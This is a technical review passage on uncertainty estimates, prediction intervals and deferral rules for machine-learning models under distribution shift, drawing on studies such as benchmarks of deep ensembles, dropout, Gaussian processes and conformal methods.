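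The straight-line result is specific to ReLUs. A GELU, a smooth alternative, becomes linear on one side and flat on the other, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that the predictions of a GELU network diverged on both sides.

Kurniawan and colleagues modelled the energy of carbon atoms with a network of tanh units, whose output always stays between −1 and 1. Units at these limits hardly respond to further changes in the input, which might explain why the spread of the predictions levelled off or shrank far from the training data. The evidence for this explanation was mixed. For extremely compressed graphene, the last layer's units were at their limits and the spread was small, but the units were also at their limits near graphene's normal spacing, well inside the training data. SchNet, a network with a different design, also gave uncertainty estimates that were too small when it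 extrapolated.

The noise output also has to extrapolate, because training included no outcomes from the new region to correct it. Many networks predict the logarithm of the noise variance. If that logarithm rises or falls by 0.02 a day after day 28, the predicted standard deviation will have almost doubled or almost halved by day 90. Chance variation among the oldest training specimens could produce either slope.

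### Dropout and the bootstrap away from the data

Dropout's spread follows the size of the network's activations, which need not grow where data are missing. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, worked out the consequences for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs. If $a_i(x)$ is the weighted sum at unit $i$ and $w_i$ is the unit's output weight, which dropout makes random, then

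$$\operatorname{Var} f(x) = \sum_i \operatorname{Var}(w_i)\,\max\big(0, a_i(x)\big)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Each $a_i$ changes linearly with the input, so each squared term is convex, and so is their sum. On the line between two points, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. So if dropout gives a small variance at two clusters of training cases, it must also give a small variance everywhere between them, whatever the weights and the dropout rate. The proof assumes that dropout is not applied to the inputs. Near-exact Bayesian sampling of the same kind of network gave much more uncertainty between the clusters, so the limit comes from dropout, not the network.

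Foong and colleagues also proved that networks with two hidden layers can produce almost any pattern of means and variances, but training may not find the right one. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers on a noisy curve with a gap in the middle, at a dropout rate of 15%. The dropout intervals had nearly the same width in the gap, beyond the ends of the data and among the training cases. The intervals from a Gaussian process and a Bayesian network widened where data were missing.

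Combining dropout networks with different starting weights restored some of the widening, but this amounts to training an ensemble. The tests used small simulated problems, and Djupskås and colleagues want further experiments before anyone rejects dropout altogether.

Bootstrapped networks also have to extrapolate, since no resample contains a case from the new region. The resamples contain different cases near the edge of the training data, which may make the networks' slopes vary more than in a deep ensemble. But if all the networks continue in a straight line where the true relation bends, they still share the resulting error.

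Near-duplicates in the training data reduce the bootstrap's spread further. Many of the atomic arrangements that Kurniawan and colleagues used were snapshots from the same simulations, and leaving some out changes the training data very little when similar ones remain. This is probably why the bootstrap's spread was often too small even on test data like the training data. For stretched diamond, which hardly overlapped with the training data, the ensembles predicted that the energy would level off when it should have risen. Most of the correct values for diamond were more than one standard deviation from the predictions.

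### When errors grow faster than intervals

In the engineering benchmark, coverage tended to fall more where errors grew more, which would not happen if intervals widened in step with the errors. Lawal and colleagues compared the growth in typical error under severe shift with the loss of coverage for the 11 methods that always return an interval, on each of the seven datasets. The rank correlation across the 77 results was 0.74, where 1 would mean that both measures put the results in the same order. For the median method, errors grew 1.4-fold on the power plant data, 3.6-fold on concrete and 70-fold on yachts.

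There are only seven datasets, so much of this correlation probably reflects differences between them. It does not mean that more accurate methods have better coverage. Under severe shift, the intervals from the three methods with the smallest errors contained only 40% to 55% of outcomes, because the intervals did not widen as the errors grew.

The benchmark's averages give a rough estimate of the size of the mismatch. If errors are normal, a 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so dividing its width by 3.92 gives the typical error it allows for. Errors in the table are percentages of the full range of outcomes.

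| Method under severe shift | Actual typical error | Error allowed for by the width | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 36% | 10% | 3.5 |
| Dropout | 23% | 8% | 2.9 |
| Gaussian process | 21% | 14% | 1.5 |

These averages combine very different datasets, and a few huge errors can dominate the actual figure. Even so, the neural networks' intervals were far too narrow for the errors they made.

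Straight-line extrapolation can also come close to the truth. In the building-energy data, the models had to extrapolate from 25% glazing to 40%, where the observed heating need averaged 25.4 kWh/m² in one run. The deep ensemble continued the upward trend and predicted 24.5. Two tree-based methods stayed at 22.8, the value they predicted for 25% glazing, because a tree predicts the same value for every input beyond its last split. The deep ensemble also had the best Winkler score on this dataset. Its extrapolation happened to be close to the true trend, but nobody could have confirmed that from the source data.

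The same uncertainty affects the choice of settings. Lawal and colleagues tuned eight methods on source data from all seven datasets, with five runs of each, and compared the improvement in Winkler score on held-out source data with the improvement on test data. The rank correlation between the two improvements was 0.33 without a shift, 0.40 under a mild shift and 0.04 under a severe one. Under severe shift, the tuned settings beat the defaults in 49% of cases. A developer who tests many settings on ordinary concrete therefore learns almost nothing about which will work on concrete outside the training range.

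### How Gaussian processes cover more

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random and uses a formula called a kernel to set how strongly its values at two inputs are correlated. The correlation usually fades with distance, so a training case reveals less about inputs further away. For a common kernel and a single noise-free training case at distance $d$, the model variance is

$$s^2\big(1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}\big),$$

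where $s$ is the standard deviation before seeing any data and $\ell$ is the length-scale, which sets how quickly the correlation fades. The model's standard deviation is 47% of $s$ at half a length-scale, 80% at one and 99% at two. The interval therefore widens with distance by design, without relying on networks to disagree.

However, $s$, $\ell$ and the choice of kernel determine how much the interval widens, and the source data provide little evidence of whether they suit the new region. With the default kernel, the Gaussian process covered every severely shifted case in the naval turbine data, but its intervals were twice as wide as the full range of outcomes. Choosing kernels on source data reduced coverage to 80% there, but raised it from 8% to 48% on the building data. Far from the data, the prediction also moves back towards the average that the model assumed at the start. At 40%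 glazing, the Gaussian process predicted 21.9 kWh/m², which was further from the observed value than the ensemble's prediction.

### What source data cannot settle

No improvement in the network or the kernel can guarantee coverage where source and target inputs do not overlap. Suppose concrete behaves identically up to 28 days in two hypothetical worlds, but at 90 days a certain mix averages 52 MPa in one and 80 MPa in the other. Measurements on specimens up to 28 days old cannot distinguish the two worlds, so a method that uses only those measurements has to return the same interval in both. If the interval is 52 ± 5.9 MPa, it has 95% coverage in the first world and almost none in the second. A wider interval could include both averages, but the mix might average 200 MPa in a third world, so only an infinitely wide interval guarantees coverage in every world.

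A guarantee therefore needs an assumption that rules out some possibilities. Suppose engineers know that concrete keeps gaining strength, but more and more slowly. If the model has the average strength and its rate of increase right at 28 days, the average at 90 days must lie between 40.3 MPa (no further gain) and 62.5 MPa (a steady gain at the 28-day rate). Extending this range by 5.9 MPa at each end to allow for noise gives an interval from 34.4 to 68.4 MPa, which contains at least 95% of outcomes. The interval is 34 MPa wide, which exceeds the producer's threshold of 15 MPa, so the model would defer.

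Without such knowledge or new measurements, the remaining option Lawal and colleagues give is to defer. The argument about possible worlds also applies to a conditional shift, even when every input is familiar.

### Building distance into the model

Several methods try to make a neural network's uncertainty grow away from its training data. *Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles provide reliable out-of-distribution uncertainty quantification* (2023) does the opposite of regularisation and favours large weights. In a linear version of the method, the variance of the predictions is

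$$\sum_k x_k^2\,\max\!\Big(\frac{c}{s_k^2} - \theta_k^2,\ 0\Big),$$

where $s_k$ reflects how much input $k$ varied in training, $\theta_k$ is its best-fitting weight and $c$ is a constant. If every training mix contained nearly the same amount of slag, the weight on slag could vary widely without spoiling the fit. The members would then disagree strongly about a mix with much more slag.

Other methods attach a Gaussian process to features that a network has learned, and train the network to preserve distances between inputs. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, a NeurIPS paper, object that distance alone is a poor guide to error. A classifier trained only near the boundary between two classes may do well far from it, whereas one trained only on extreme cases may fail near the boundary. Their method, VIDS, tries to learn which shifts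 matter:

1. It draws many small random samples from the training data. By chance, some differ noticeably from the full dataset and so imitate a covariate shift.
2. It trains a second network that takes both the training inputs and the new input and returns a distribution over the prediction layer's weights. In Bayesian terms, the prior adapts to each new input.
3. It penalises differences in performance between the samples, so that the result does not suit only some of the imitated shifts.

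In one simulation, Slavutsky and Blei trained on inputs from 0 to 0.5 and tested on inputs from 0 to 1, with noise that grew with the input. VIDS had the smallest prediction error and was the only one of four distance-aware methods to reproduce the growing noise. In datasets on house prices, concrete and wine, they drew 90% of the training cases from one cluster of inputs and 90% of the test cases from another. VIDS had the lowest average prediction error on all three datasets, and the highest accuracy in six image-classification tests.

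These results do not show that VIDS restores coverage, because on the real data Slavutsky and Blei report accuracy and prediction error, not the share of outcomes inside an interval. They also did not compare VIDS with a deep ensemble. Their main theoretical result, that some small sample will resemble the target data, assumes that the target inputs lie within the range of the source inputs. That assumption fails for a 90-day-old specimen when all the source specimens are younger, because resampling them cannot produce one that old.

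Intervals that widen with distance from the training data also do not widen when the inputs stay similar but their relation to the outcome changes. On the winter air-quality readings, the two Gaussian process methods had the lowest coverage of the 11 methods, at 71% to 72%, although they had done comparatively well when the models had to extrapolate.

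## What must an uncertainty score get right for deferral to work?

Coverage often falls after a distribution shift, but a deferral rule doesn't use coverage directly. It sends cases with wide intervals to a person, which works if those are the cases where the expected harm from the model's answer outweighs the value of the person's time. This condition can hold with coverage far below 95%, and exactly 95% coverage doesn't guarantee it.

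### When is deferring cheaper than answering?

The basic result, Chow's rule, dates from 1970 and concerns models that choose a label. Suppose a model has to say whether a mix will reach 40 MPa. A wrong answer costs 1 and a deferral costs $c$. If the likelier answer is right with probability $p$, giving it costs $1-p$ on average, so the model should defer when

$$1 - p > c .$$

With $c = 0.2$, the model should answer only if $p$ is at least 0.8. The exact value of $p$ doesn't otherwise matter. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of 0.88 and 0.96, which lead to the same decision.

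*GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that can be used to check the rule. Its model chooses among listed options and gives a probability for its choice. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures, with a penalty of 1 for an error and 0.2 for a deferral.

| Probability needed to answer | Answer rate | Accuracy of the answers | Cost per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
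| None | 100% | 81.5% | 18.5 |
| 0.5 | 90.8% | 86.2% | 14.4 |
| 0.6 | 82.9% | 89.5% | 12.1 |
| 0.7 | 76.1% | 92.0% | 10.9 |
| 0.8 | 67.9% | 95.0% | 9.8 |
| 0.9 | 56.0% | 97.4% | 10.3 |

Of these thresholds, 0.8 gives the lowest loss, as Chow's rule predicts. That prediction depends on the model's probabilities being about right, and on these questions they differed from actual accuracy by 2.0 percentage points on average. For knowledge questions the difference was 7.5 points, so 0.8 may be a worse choice there.

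The same reasoning applies to quantities. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection*, charge the squared error for each answer and a fixed $c$ for each case that goes to a person. For any given model, the best rule defers when the expected squared error at that input exceeds $c$:

$$\mathbb E\big[(Y - \hat f(x))^2 \mid X = x\big] = \sigma_{\text{noise}}^2(x) + \big(f(x) - \hat f(x)\big)^2 > c .$$

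The second term is unknown for a new case, so the developer has to substitute the estimated model variance, which leaves out any shared error. Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, derived the rule for the ideal case, in which the model predicts the true average everywhere. The second term is then zero, and the rule defers wherever the noise variance exceeds the cost of deferring.

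Suppose a test batch costs the producer as much as a squared error of 16 MPa². The model should then answer for the familiar mix from the earlier example, where the expected squared error is $9 + 1 = 10$, and defer for the unusual mix, where it is $9 + 16 = 25$. If errors are normal and the 95% intervals are correct, a cost of 16 means deferring when the interval is wider than $3.92 \times \sqrt{16} \approx 15.7$ MPa. The producer's threshold of 15 MPa corresponds to a cost of about 14.6.

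*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) extends the rule to a cost $c(x)$ that depends on the input. For example, a 90-day strength test takes much longer than a 7-day test, so the same interval width could justify a test at 7 days but not at 90. If the engineer's own estimates are also poor for unusual mixes, deferring those mixes helps less than their interval widths suggest.

Squared error may also be the wrong loss. Suppose a bridge needs concrete of at least 30 MPa, and the model defers whenever its interval is wider than 15 MPa. It would defer on a mix with an interval of 50 to 75 MPa, even though the whole interval meets the requirement, and answer on a mix with an interval of 26 to 36 MPa, which may be too weak. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical version, in which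 a prediction set that contains both "healthy" and "sick" leads to more tests, and a set that excludes one of them supports a decision.

### Order and scale

Often the limit on deferral is the person's time rather than a price per case. If the engineer can review a fifth of the mixes, the producer can sort them by score and defer the top fifth. Denis and colleagues showed that the best rule under such a budget uses only the order of the cases. To defer a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, the rule sets the threshold at the variance that a share $1-\varepsilon$ of cases do not exceed. Doubling every score, or taking its logarithm, changes the threshold in the same way, so the decisions stay the same.

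Their method estimates the average and the variance from labelled data, then sets the threshold on a second sample that needs no labels. With $N$ unlabelled cases, the gap between the actual and target share of deferrals shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt N$. They also worked out how much a wrong order increases the loss. Each case on the wrong side of the threshold $\lambda$ adds $|\sigma^2(x) - \lambda|$. If $\lambda$ is 16, answering on a mix with a variance of 17 adds 1 to the loss, and answering on one with a variance of 100 adds 84. Mistakes near the threshold add little, so the order matters most for the cases furthest from it.

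When each deferral has a fixed cost, the scale of the scores also matters. An invented example shows that both requirements are distinct from coverage. Half of a producer's mixes are steady, with an error standard deviation of 2 MPa, and half are variable, with one of 6 MPa. The errors are normally distributed, and the model predicts every average correctly. The four methods differ only in their intervals. In the fifth column, the producer defers the half of the mixes with the widest intervals, breaking ties at random. In the last column, each deferral costs 16, and the producer defers mixes whose intervals are wider than the matching threshold of 15.7 MPa.

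| Intervals | Half-width, steady | Half-width, variable | Coverage | Squared error of answered mixes, half deferred | Average cost per mix, deferral costs 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for each mix | 3.9 | 11.8 | 95% | 4 | 10 |
| Constant width | 9.9 | 9.9 | 95% | 20 | 16 |
| Wrong order | 12.0 | 9.9 | 95% | 36 | 16 |
| Correct, then halved | 2.0 | 5.9 | 67% | 4 | 20 |

The top three rows have the same coverage, but under the budget the squared error on the answered mixes ranges from 4 to 36. Constant-width intervals contain almost every outcome for the steady mixes and 90% for the variable ones, which averages to 95%. Because the widths are all equal, the producer can't use them to choose which mixes to defer, so deferring half leaves the error at 20, the same as answering on all of them. With the order reversed, the model defers the steady mixes and answers on the variable ones,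 which raises the error to 36.

Halving the correct intervals cuts coverage to 67% but does not change which mixes the model defers on under the budget. When each deferral instead carries a penalty of 16, the halved intervals perform worst of the four, because even the variable mixes have intervals only 11.8 MPa wide and so the model never defers.

A developer with labelled cases can avoid this by using the outcomes to choose the threshold. Trying different thresholds on past mixes would show that the halved intervals need a threshold of 7.8 MPa to work as well as the correct ones. That threshold stays right only while a given interval width corresponds to the same size of error, and a distribution shift can change that relationship.

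In the example, 95% coverage for each individual mix would be enough, because all the errors have the same shape. But suppose that for one recipe 98% of errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 MPa, and the other 2% are 30 MPa in either direction because of contaminated batches. An interval of ±2.2 MPa has 95% coverage for that recipe, although its expected squared error is 19. An ordinary recipe with a standard deviation of 3 MPa has an interval of ±5.9 MPa and an expected squared error of 9. Ranking the two recipes by interval width therefore puts them in the wrong order, even though both intervals have 95% coverage.

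### Why recalibration may not help

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measured how far a classifier that may abstain falls short of a perfect ordering, in which every right answer ranks above every wrong one. If a model is right on a share $a$ of all cases and answers a share $r$, perfect ordering gives an accuracy of

$$1 \ \text{ if } r \le a, \qquad \frac{a}{r} \ \text{ if } r > a .$$

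The model in *GLiDE* is right on 81.5% of questions when it answers all of them. When it answers 82.9% and defers on the rest, its accuracy is 89.5%, about 9 percentage points below the 98.3% it would reach if its uncertainty score ranked every correct answer ahead of every wrong one. When it answers 67.9%, the gap is 5 points.

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to five sources:

- noise in the labels, which no model can predict
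- limits of the model, which make it less accurate than the best possible classifier
- ranking errors, where the score puts a likely mistake above a likely right answer
- chance variation in a finite test set
- imperfect training and distribution shift.

They define the ranking part exactly. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the model's answer at $x$ is right, $A$ the set of cases it answers, and $A^*$ the equally large set with the highest values of $\eta$. The ranking error is

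$$\mathbb E[\eta(X) \mid X \in A^*] - \mathbb E[\eta(X) \mid X \in A] .$$

The five parts add up to an upper bound on the gap, so they are not shares of the gap itself. In the two-label case, the formula for the limits of the model gives zero wherever the classifier answers 1, even if that answer is nearly always wrong, so the bound can fail for a bad classifier. Using the classifier's extra error relative to the best possible classifier would fix this. The flaw does not affect the ranking part.

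Recalibration replaces each score $s$ with a corrected value $\varphi(s)$. If $\varphi$ always increases with $s$, the cases keep their order, so the set $A$ and its accuracy do not change at a given answer rate. The corrected probabilities can be much closer to the truth while the ranking error stays the same. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis (Rabanser, 2025), includes this analysis and concludes that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

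The corrections that Gustafsson et al. and Palmer et al. fitted on held-out data also keep the intervals in the same order of width. Such corrections can raise coverage from 67% to 95% without changing which cases the model defers under a fixed budget. They matter when each deferral carries a penalty, because the decision to defer then depends on the scale of the uncertainty, which they correct.

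Temperature scaling, the most common correction for classifiers, is a partial exception. It divides the network's raw outputs by a constant, which can reorder cases when there are more than two labels. Suppose a network gives one image probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 for two labels, and another image 0.55 for one label and 0.09 for each of five others. With a temperature of 0.5, the top probabilities become 0.69 and 0.88, so the second image now ranks higher. In practice the effect is small. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling made three networks' probabilities more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Deep ensembles of five networks reduced the gap most, because averaging the members' predictions can change the order. Methods that sort scores into a few bins can make the ranking worse, since all cases in a bin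 get the same score.

Rabanser and Papernot also describe a test for ranking errors. The developer trains a second model to predict whether the first will be right. If the second model picks out mistakes better than the first model's own confidence does, the inputs contain information that the ranking does not use. They relate this to work by Gollakota and colleagues, who showed that predicting a model's errors well is equivalent to calibrating it within many subgroups at once. Calibration within many subgroups is therefore much stronger evidence of good ranking than calibration on average.

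### Coverage among the answered cases

Coverage on the cases a model keeps after deferral can also differ from its overall coverage. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, and the 800 narrow intervals have 94% coverage and the 200 wide ones have 99%. Together they contain 950 outcomes, so overall coverage is 95%. If the model defers the cases with wide intervals, coverage on the rest is only 94%. If the narrow intervals had 96% coverage and the wide ones 91%, overall coverage would still be 95%, but deferral would raise it to 96%.

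The possible loss grows as the model answers fewer cases. In the worst case, all the misses are among the answered cases, so with 95% coverage overall and an answer rate $r$, their coverage is at least

$$1 - \frac{0.05}{r} .$$

This is 93.75% at an answer rate of 80%, 90% at 50%, and only 50% at 10%.

The worst case always occurs in the medical example of Solomon and colleagues. A set that lists both "healthy" and "sick" cannot miss the true label, so every miss occurs among the patients who get a definite answer. If 50 of 1,000 sets miss and 400 list both labels, coverage among the other 600 patients is 91.7%.

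*Selective Prediction Intervals* (Rubi and Katz, 2026) found a similar loss of coverage on 18 tabular datasets without a deliberate shift. Its networks return 95% intervals. When the model answered only the cases that met a width threshold, about 70% of the total, median coverage among those cases was 88.7%. On the concrete dataset, it was 80.9%.

To see why, they measured how well interval width identifies two kinds of failure. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a wider interval than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Among cases whose interval contained the outcome, the median AUROC for large errors in the point estimate was 0.72. For outcomes outside the interval, the median was 0.38, so these misses tended to have narrower intervals.

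If every interval had 95% coverage at its own input, misses would be equally common at all widths and the second figure would be 0.5. So the widths of even perfect intervals don't help in avoiding misses, and a figure of 0.38 shows that the narrow intervals were too narrow. The training method may have contributed, since it rewards narrow intervals as long as overall coverage is near 95%. Ordinary deep ensembles or dropout may give a different figure.

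Rubi and Katz instead train the network to decide when to answer. It has two extra outputs, one trained on the loss for intervals and one on the error of the point estimate, and it answers only if both are high enough. At about the same answer rate, median coverage of the answered cases was 94.6%, and 85.0% on the concrete data. The intervals it kept were about 9% wider than those the width threshold kept, but their Winkler score was better on all 18 datasets because far fewer outcomes fell outside them.

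They also combined five interval networks into an ensemble and ranked cases by how much the members disagreed. This was worse at reducing error on the answered cases than ranking by the ensemble's interval width on 18 of 20 datasets, including two image datasets. This may be because disagreement leaves out the noise, which is part of the expected loss in the deferral rule for squared error.

Rubi and Katz trained the predictions and the decision to answer together, whereas Li and colleagues recommend fitting the predictor to all the data first, because a predictor that learns only from the cases it expects to answer may never correct its large errors on the others. Li and colleagues' proof that nothing is lost this way requires a model flexible enough to represent the true average. For less flexible models, they reproduce a classification example with 35 points. The most accurate straight-line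 classifier gets 24 right and must pass 20 points to an infallible person to reach 34 right in total. A less accurate line, which gets 21 right, reaches 34 after passing on only 15. Rubi and Katz's results also favour joint training, since adding the extra outputs to a finished network gave worse results on 15 of the 18 datasets. Their network may avoid leaving large errors uncorrected because it has a further set of outputs that learn from every case.

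### Guarantees for the answered cases

Statisticians have studied this problem for two decades. According to Solomon and colleagues, Benjamini and Yekutieli pointed out in 2005 that confidence intervals lose coverage when researchers report only a selection of them. They proposed controlling the false coverage rate, the expected share of misses among the selected intervals:

$$\text{FCR} = \mathbb E\left[\frac{\text{number of answered cases outside their interval}}{\max(1,\ \text{number of answered cases})}\right].$$

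*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) uses a related requirement, selection-conditional coverage, which is the probability that an interval contains the outcome given that the rule selected the case. Both requirements are easier to meet than 95% coverage at every input. *Online Control of the False Coverage Rate and False Sign Rate* (2019) makes this comparison and controls the false coverage rate for cases that arrive one at a time.

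*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the main remedy, which is to set the intervals using only held-out cases that the rule would also have selected. For the concrete producer, the steps would be:

1. Fix the deferral rule, using the training data alone.
2. Apply it to held-out mixes and keep only those on which the model would answer.
3. Set the size of the intervals from the errors on these mixes.

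If the new mixes come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the answered mixes in both groups are comparable, and the intervals have at least 95% coverage on average. A rule such as "defer the widest fifth of today's orders" is harder to handle, because the decision on one order depends on the others. *Confidence on the Focal* allows for such selection rules.

Solomon and colleagues choose the cases and the prediction sets together. They first list the sets that would be informative, such as those with at most two labels. For each case, they score every informative set $C$ by

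$$w(C)\,P(C) + \mu\,\big[P(C) - 0.90\big],$$

where $P(C)$ is the estimated probability that $C$ contains the right label, $w(C)$ is larger for more precise sets and 0.90 is the target coverage. The model reports the set with the highest score, or defers if no score is positive. The number $\mu$ acts as a price for falling short of the target, and the method uses held-out cases to find the smallest $\mu$ that keeps the estimated share of misses below 10%.

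Suppose three labels have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $w(C)$ is one divided by the number of labels in $C$. The best single label scores $0.5 - 0.4\mu$, and the best pair scores $0.4 - 0.1\mu$. The model reports one label when $\mu$ is below 1/3, reports the pair when $\mu$ is between 1/3 and 4, and defers when $\mu$ is 4 or more. If the probabilities were 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, the best pair would contain the right label with probability 0.95, and the model would answer at any value of $\mu$.

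A coverage guarantee for the answered cases does not ensure that the model answers the right cases. For example, a model that gives every case an interval of the same width and defers by coin toss can still have 95% coverage among the cases it answers.

### What coverage is good for

Kompa and colleagues argue that coverage is the easiest measure of uncertainty to interpret for users such as doctors, who may not know what a particular Brier score means but can understand that 91 of 100 intervals contained the outcome. Coverage is also less sensitive to outliers than the log-likelihood, which a few very improbable outcomes can dominate. In their tests on corrupted photographs, ranking the methods by coverage gave almost the same order as ranking them by the usual measure of calibration error.

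Coverage is insensitive to outliers, which is a drawback for deferral because an outcome 1 MPa outside its interval counts the same as one 30 MPa outside.

Gustafsson and colleagues prefer coverage to measures of ranking because a ranking can be perfect even if every uncertainty estimate is far too small. The halved intervals in the earlier table, for example, would get a perfect score on a ranking test, but their coverage of 67% shows that they are too narrow. This matters whenever the producer compares a width with a cost, or an engineer interprets an interval literally. For models that may abstain, Gustafsson and colleagues calculate coverage on the answered cases only and report the answer rate next to it, since good coverage may have little practical value if the model answers very few cases.

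Checking the scale of the scores can also expose deliberate misuse. Rabanser's thesis shows that a model's owner could make it appear uncertain about certain people in order to deny them a service, without losing accuracy. The order of the scores does not reveal this, but a calibration audit can detect that the model is right far more often than its confidence scores imply. For 95% intervals, the corresponding sign would be coverage well above 95% in the affected group.

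Measuring coverage separately for narrow and wide intervals makes the check more useful for deferral and needs no extra data. The wrongly ordered intervals in the table average 95% coverage, but it would be 100% for the wide ones and 90% for the narrow ones. For the halved intervals, coverage would be 67% in both groups, which suggests a scale error that a single correction factor can fix.

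## Does interval width still pick out the errors after a shift?

Intervals that are too narrow after a shift can still show which cases to defer if the widest ones belong to the cases with the largest errors, but a width threshold fixed on source data may no longer work. Suppose a shift triples the concrete producer's errors but leaves every interval at its old width. The error standard deviation rises to 9.5 MPa for the familiar mix and 15 MPa for the unusual mix, while their intervals are still 12.4 and 19.6 MPa wide. A rule that defers the fifth of the day's orders with the widest intervals would still choose the right mixes. A rule that defers when the interval is wider than 15 MPa would still answer on the familiar mix, although the expected squared error for that mix has risen from 10 to 90, far above the 14.6 at which the rule was meant to start deferring.

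### Width and error in the engineering benchmark

In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, only weighted conformal prediction could abstain. To see whether width could still guide deferral under the severe shift, they calculated the rank correlation between interval width and absolute prediction error. The deep ensemble's median correlation across the seven datasets was 0.65, although its intervals contained only 60% of outcomes.

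That is a high value, because even correct intervals have a width–error correlation below 1. Width describes the typical size of an error, but the error on any one cylinder also depends on chance. In the earlier example, the error standard deviation was 2 MPa for half of the mixes and 6 MPa for the other half. Correct intervals for those mixes have a correlation of 0.51, and halving all their widths would not change it.

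However, the result varied across datasets. The mean over the seven datasets was 0.52 and the median was 0.65, so the three weakest must have averaged about 0.35 or less.

Tree-based methods did much worse. For the two that predict quantiles directly, the median correlation was 0.22 to 0.23, because a tree's intervals stop changing beyond the training range. The simplest conformal method, which gives every interval the same width, had a correlation of about zero. Rescaling these widths could not make them informative.

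Lawal and colleagues conclude that the members of the deep ensemble disagree more where they are wrong, but not by enough to maintain coverage. Multiplying all the interval widths by a single factor fitted to errors on the target data could restore coverage without changing which intervals are widest. They did not test a factor fitted to the source data, but it is unlikely to help. The ensemble's intervals already had 96% coverage on the source data, so the best factor would be close to 1.

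They did not test a fixed width threshold either, but their averages give a rough idea of how one would perform. The deep ensemble's typical error rose sevenfold, from 5% of the range of outcomes without a shift to 36% under the severe shift. An interval correctly sized for a 5% error is about 20% of the range wide, and the average width under the severe shift was 41%, so width only about doubled. A threshold chosen on source data would probably have deferred some of the shifted cases, but the error at any given width would have been much larger than without the shift.

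### Thresholds fixed before the shift

Gustafsson and colleagues did set their thresholds in advance. They calculated an uncertainty score for every validation image and chose the threshold that 95% of those images stayed below. On images from the same source, the model therefore answers about 95% of the time. They then ran the rule on the shifted test images and measured the coverage of the 90% intervals among the images that the model answered. They compared four scores:

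- **Predicted variance** is the noise variance that a single network predicts for the image.
- **Disagreement** is the variance of the five members' predictions in a deep ensemble.
- **Feature density** uses the 512 numbers, called features, to which the network reduces an image before its final layers. A mixture of four normal distributions, fitted to the features of the training images, gives the density at a new image. A low density marks the image as unfamiliar.
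- **Neighbour distance** is the average distance between the image's features and those of the 10 most similar training images.

The table shows the deep ensemble's results with disagreement and with feature density, which in this case is an average over the five members.

| Test images | Coverage, all images | Coverage, deferring on disagreement | Answer rate | Coverage, deferring on feature density | Answer rate |
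|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell count, no shift | 90% | 90% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Cell count, tails | 59% | 66% | 75% | 88% | 54% |
| Cell count, gap | 71% | 68% | 91% | 90% | 49% |
| Chair angle, tails | 62% | 75% | 77% | 90% | 65% |
| Chair angle, gap | 73% | 79% | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Wealth | 87% | 85% | 87% | 87% | 94% |
| Left ventricular volume | 80% | 76% | 69% | 80% | 65% |
| Brain tumour area | 87% | 88% | 98% | 87% | 99% |
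| Skin lesion area | 82% | 82% | 78% | 83% | 84% |
| Area of cell nuclei | 55% | 56% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Building area | 81% | 84% | 57% | 85% | 69% |

On the synthetic shifts, feature density brought coverage back to about 90%. It seems to have done so by deferring nearly every image outside the training range. In the "tails" version of the cell-counting task, about half of the images have counts within that range, so a model that answered 95% of those and no others would answer about 47.5% of all images. For the chairs, two-thirds of the angles are within the range, and the same calculation gives 63%. The actual answer rates were close to these, at 54% and 65%. A single network did equally well with feature density. Its coverage on the "tails" task rose from 54% to 89% at an answer rate of 54%. Neighbour distance raised it to 86% at an answer rate of 57%.

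Disagreement between the networks was less reliable. In the "gap" version of the cell-counting task, the model still answered 91% of the images. If it answered 95% of the images with familiar counts, it must have answered almost 90% of those with counts in the gap. This fits the earlier explanation that training cases on both sides of a gap keep the networks' predictions close together.

Predicted variance helped a single network in only one of the four synthetic shifts, the "tails" version of the cell-counting task, where coverage rose from 54% to 69% when the model answered 69% of the images. In the other three, coverage changed by less than 3 percentage points, and the model still answered at least 92% of the images. This weak result is unsurprising because training does not teach the network to predict higher variance on unfamiliar images.

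### Why the real images were harder

None of the scores improved coverage much on the six real datasets. For the deep ensemble, deferring on disagreement removed 19% of the images on average and left average coverage almost unchanged, going from 78.6% to 78.4%. Deferring on feature density removed 17% and raised coverage from 78.6% to 79.5%. For a single network, feature density raised average coverage from 75.6% to 77.8%, mostly because coverage rose 7 points on the building images. Neighbour distance lowered coverage on those images from 70% to 65%.

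The heart images are the most puzzling case. Using feature density, the single network deferred 29% of them, but coverage rose only from 73% on all the images to 75% on those it kept. About 68% of the deferred images therefore had intervals that contained the true volume. These images were unusual by this measure, but their intervals were only slightly worse than the rest. Deferring by disagreement lowered the deep ensemble's coverage from 80% to 76%. The deferred images had about 87% coverage, so the rule removed the cases with the more reliable intervals.

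Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain the difference between the synthetic and real images. They suggest that real images may need a better model of which inputs are typical. Changing the number of normal distributions, the number of neighbours or the measure of distance had no consistent effect. Another possible reason, for the heart images, is that the shift is partly conditional, so an image can look ordinary and still be paired with a larger volume than it would have been in training. Even a better model of the inputs would give such an image a high density.

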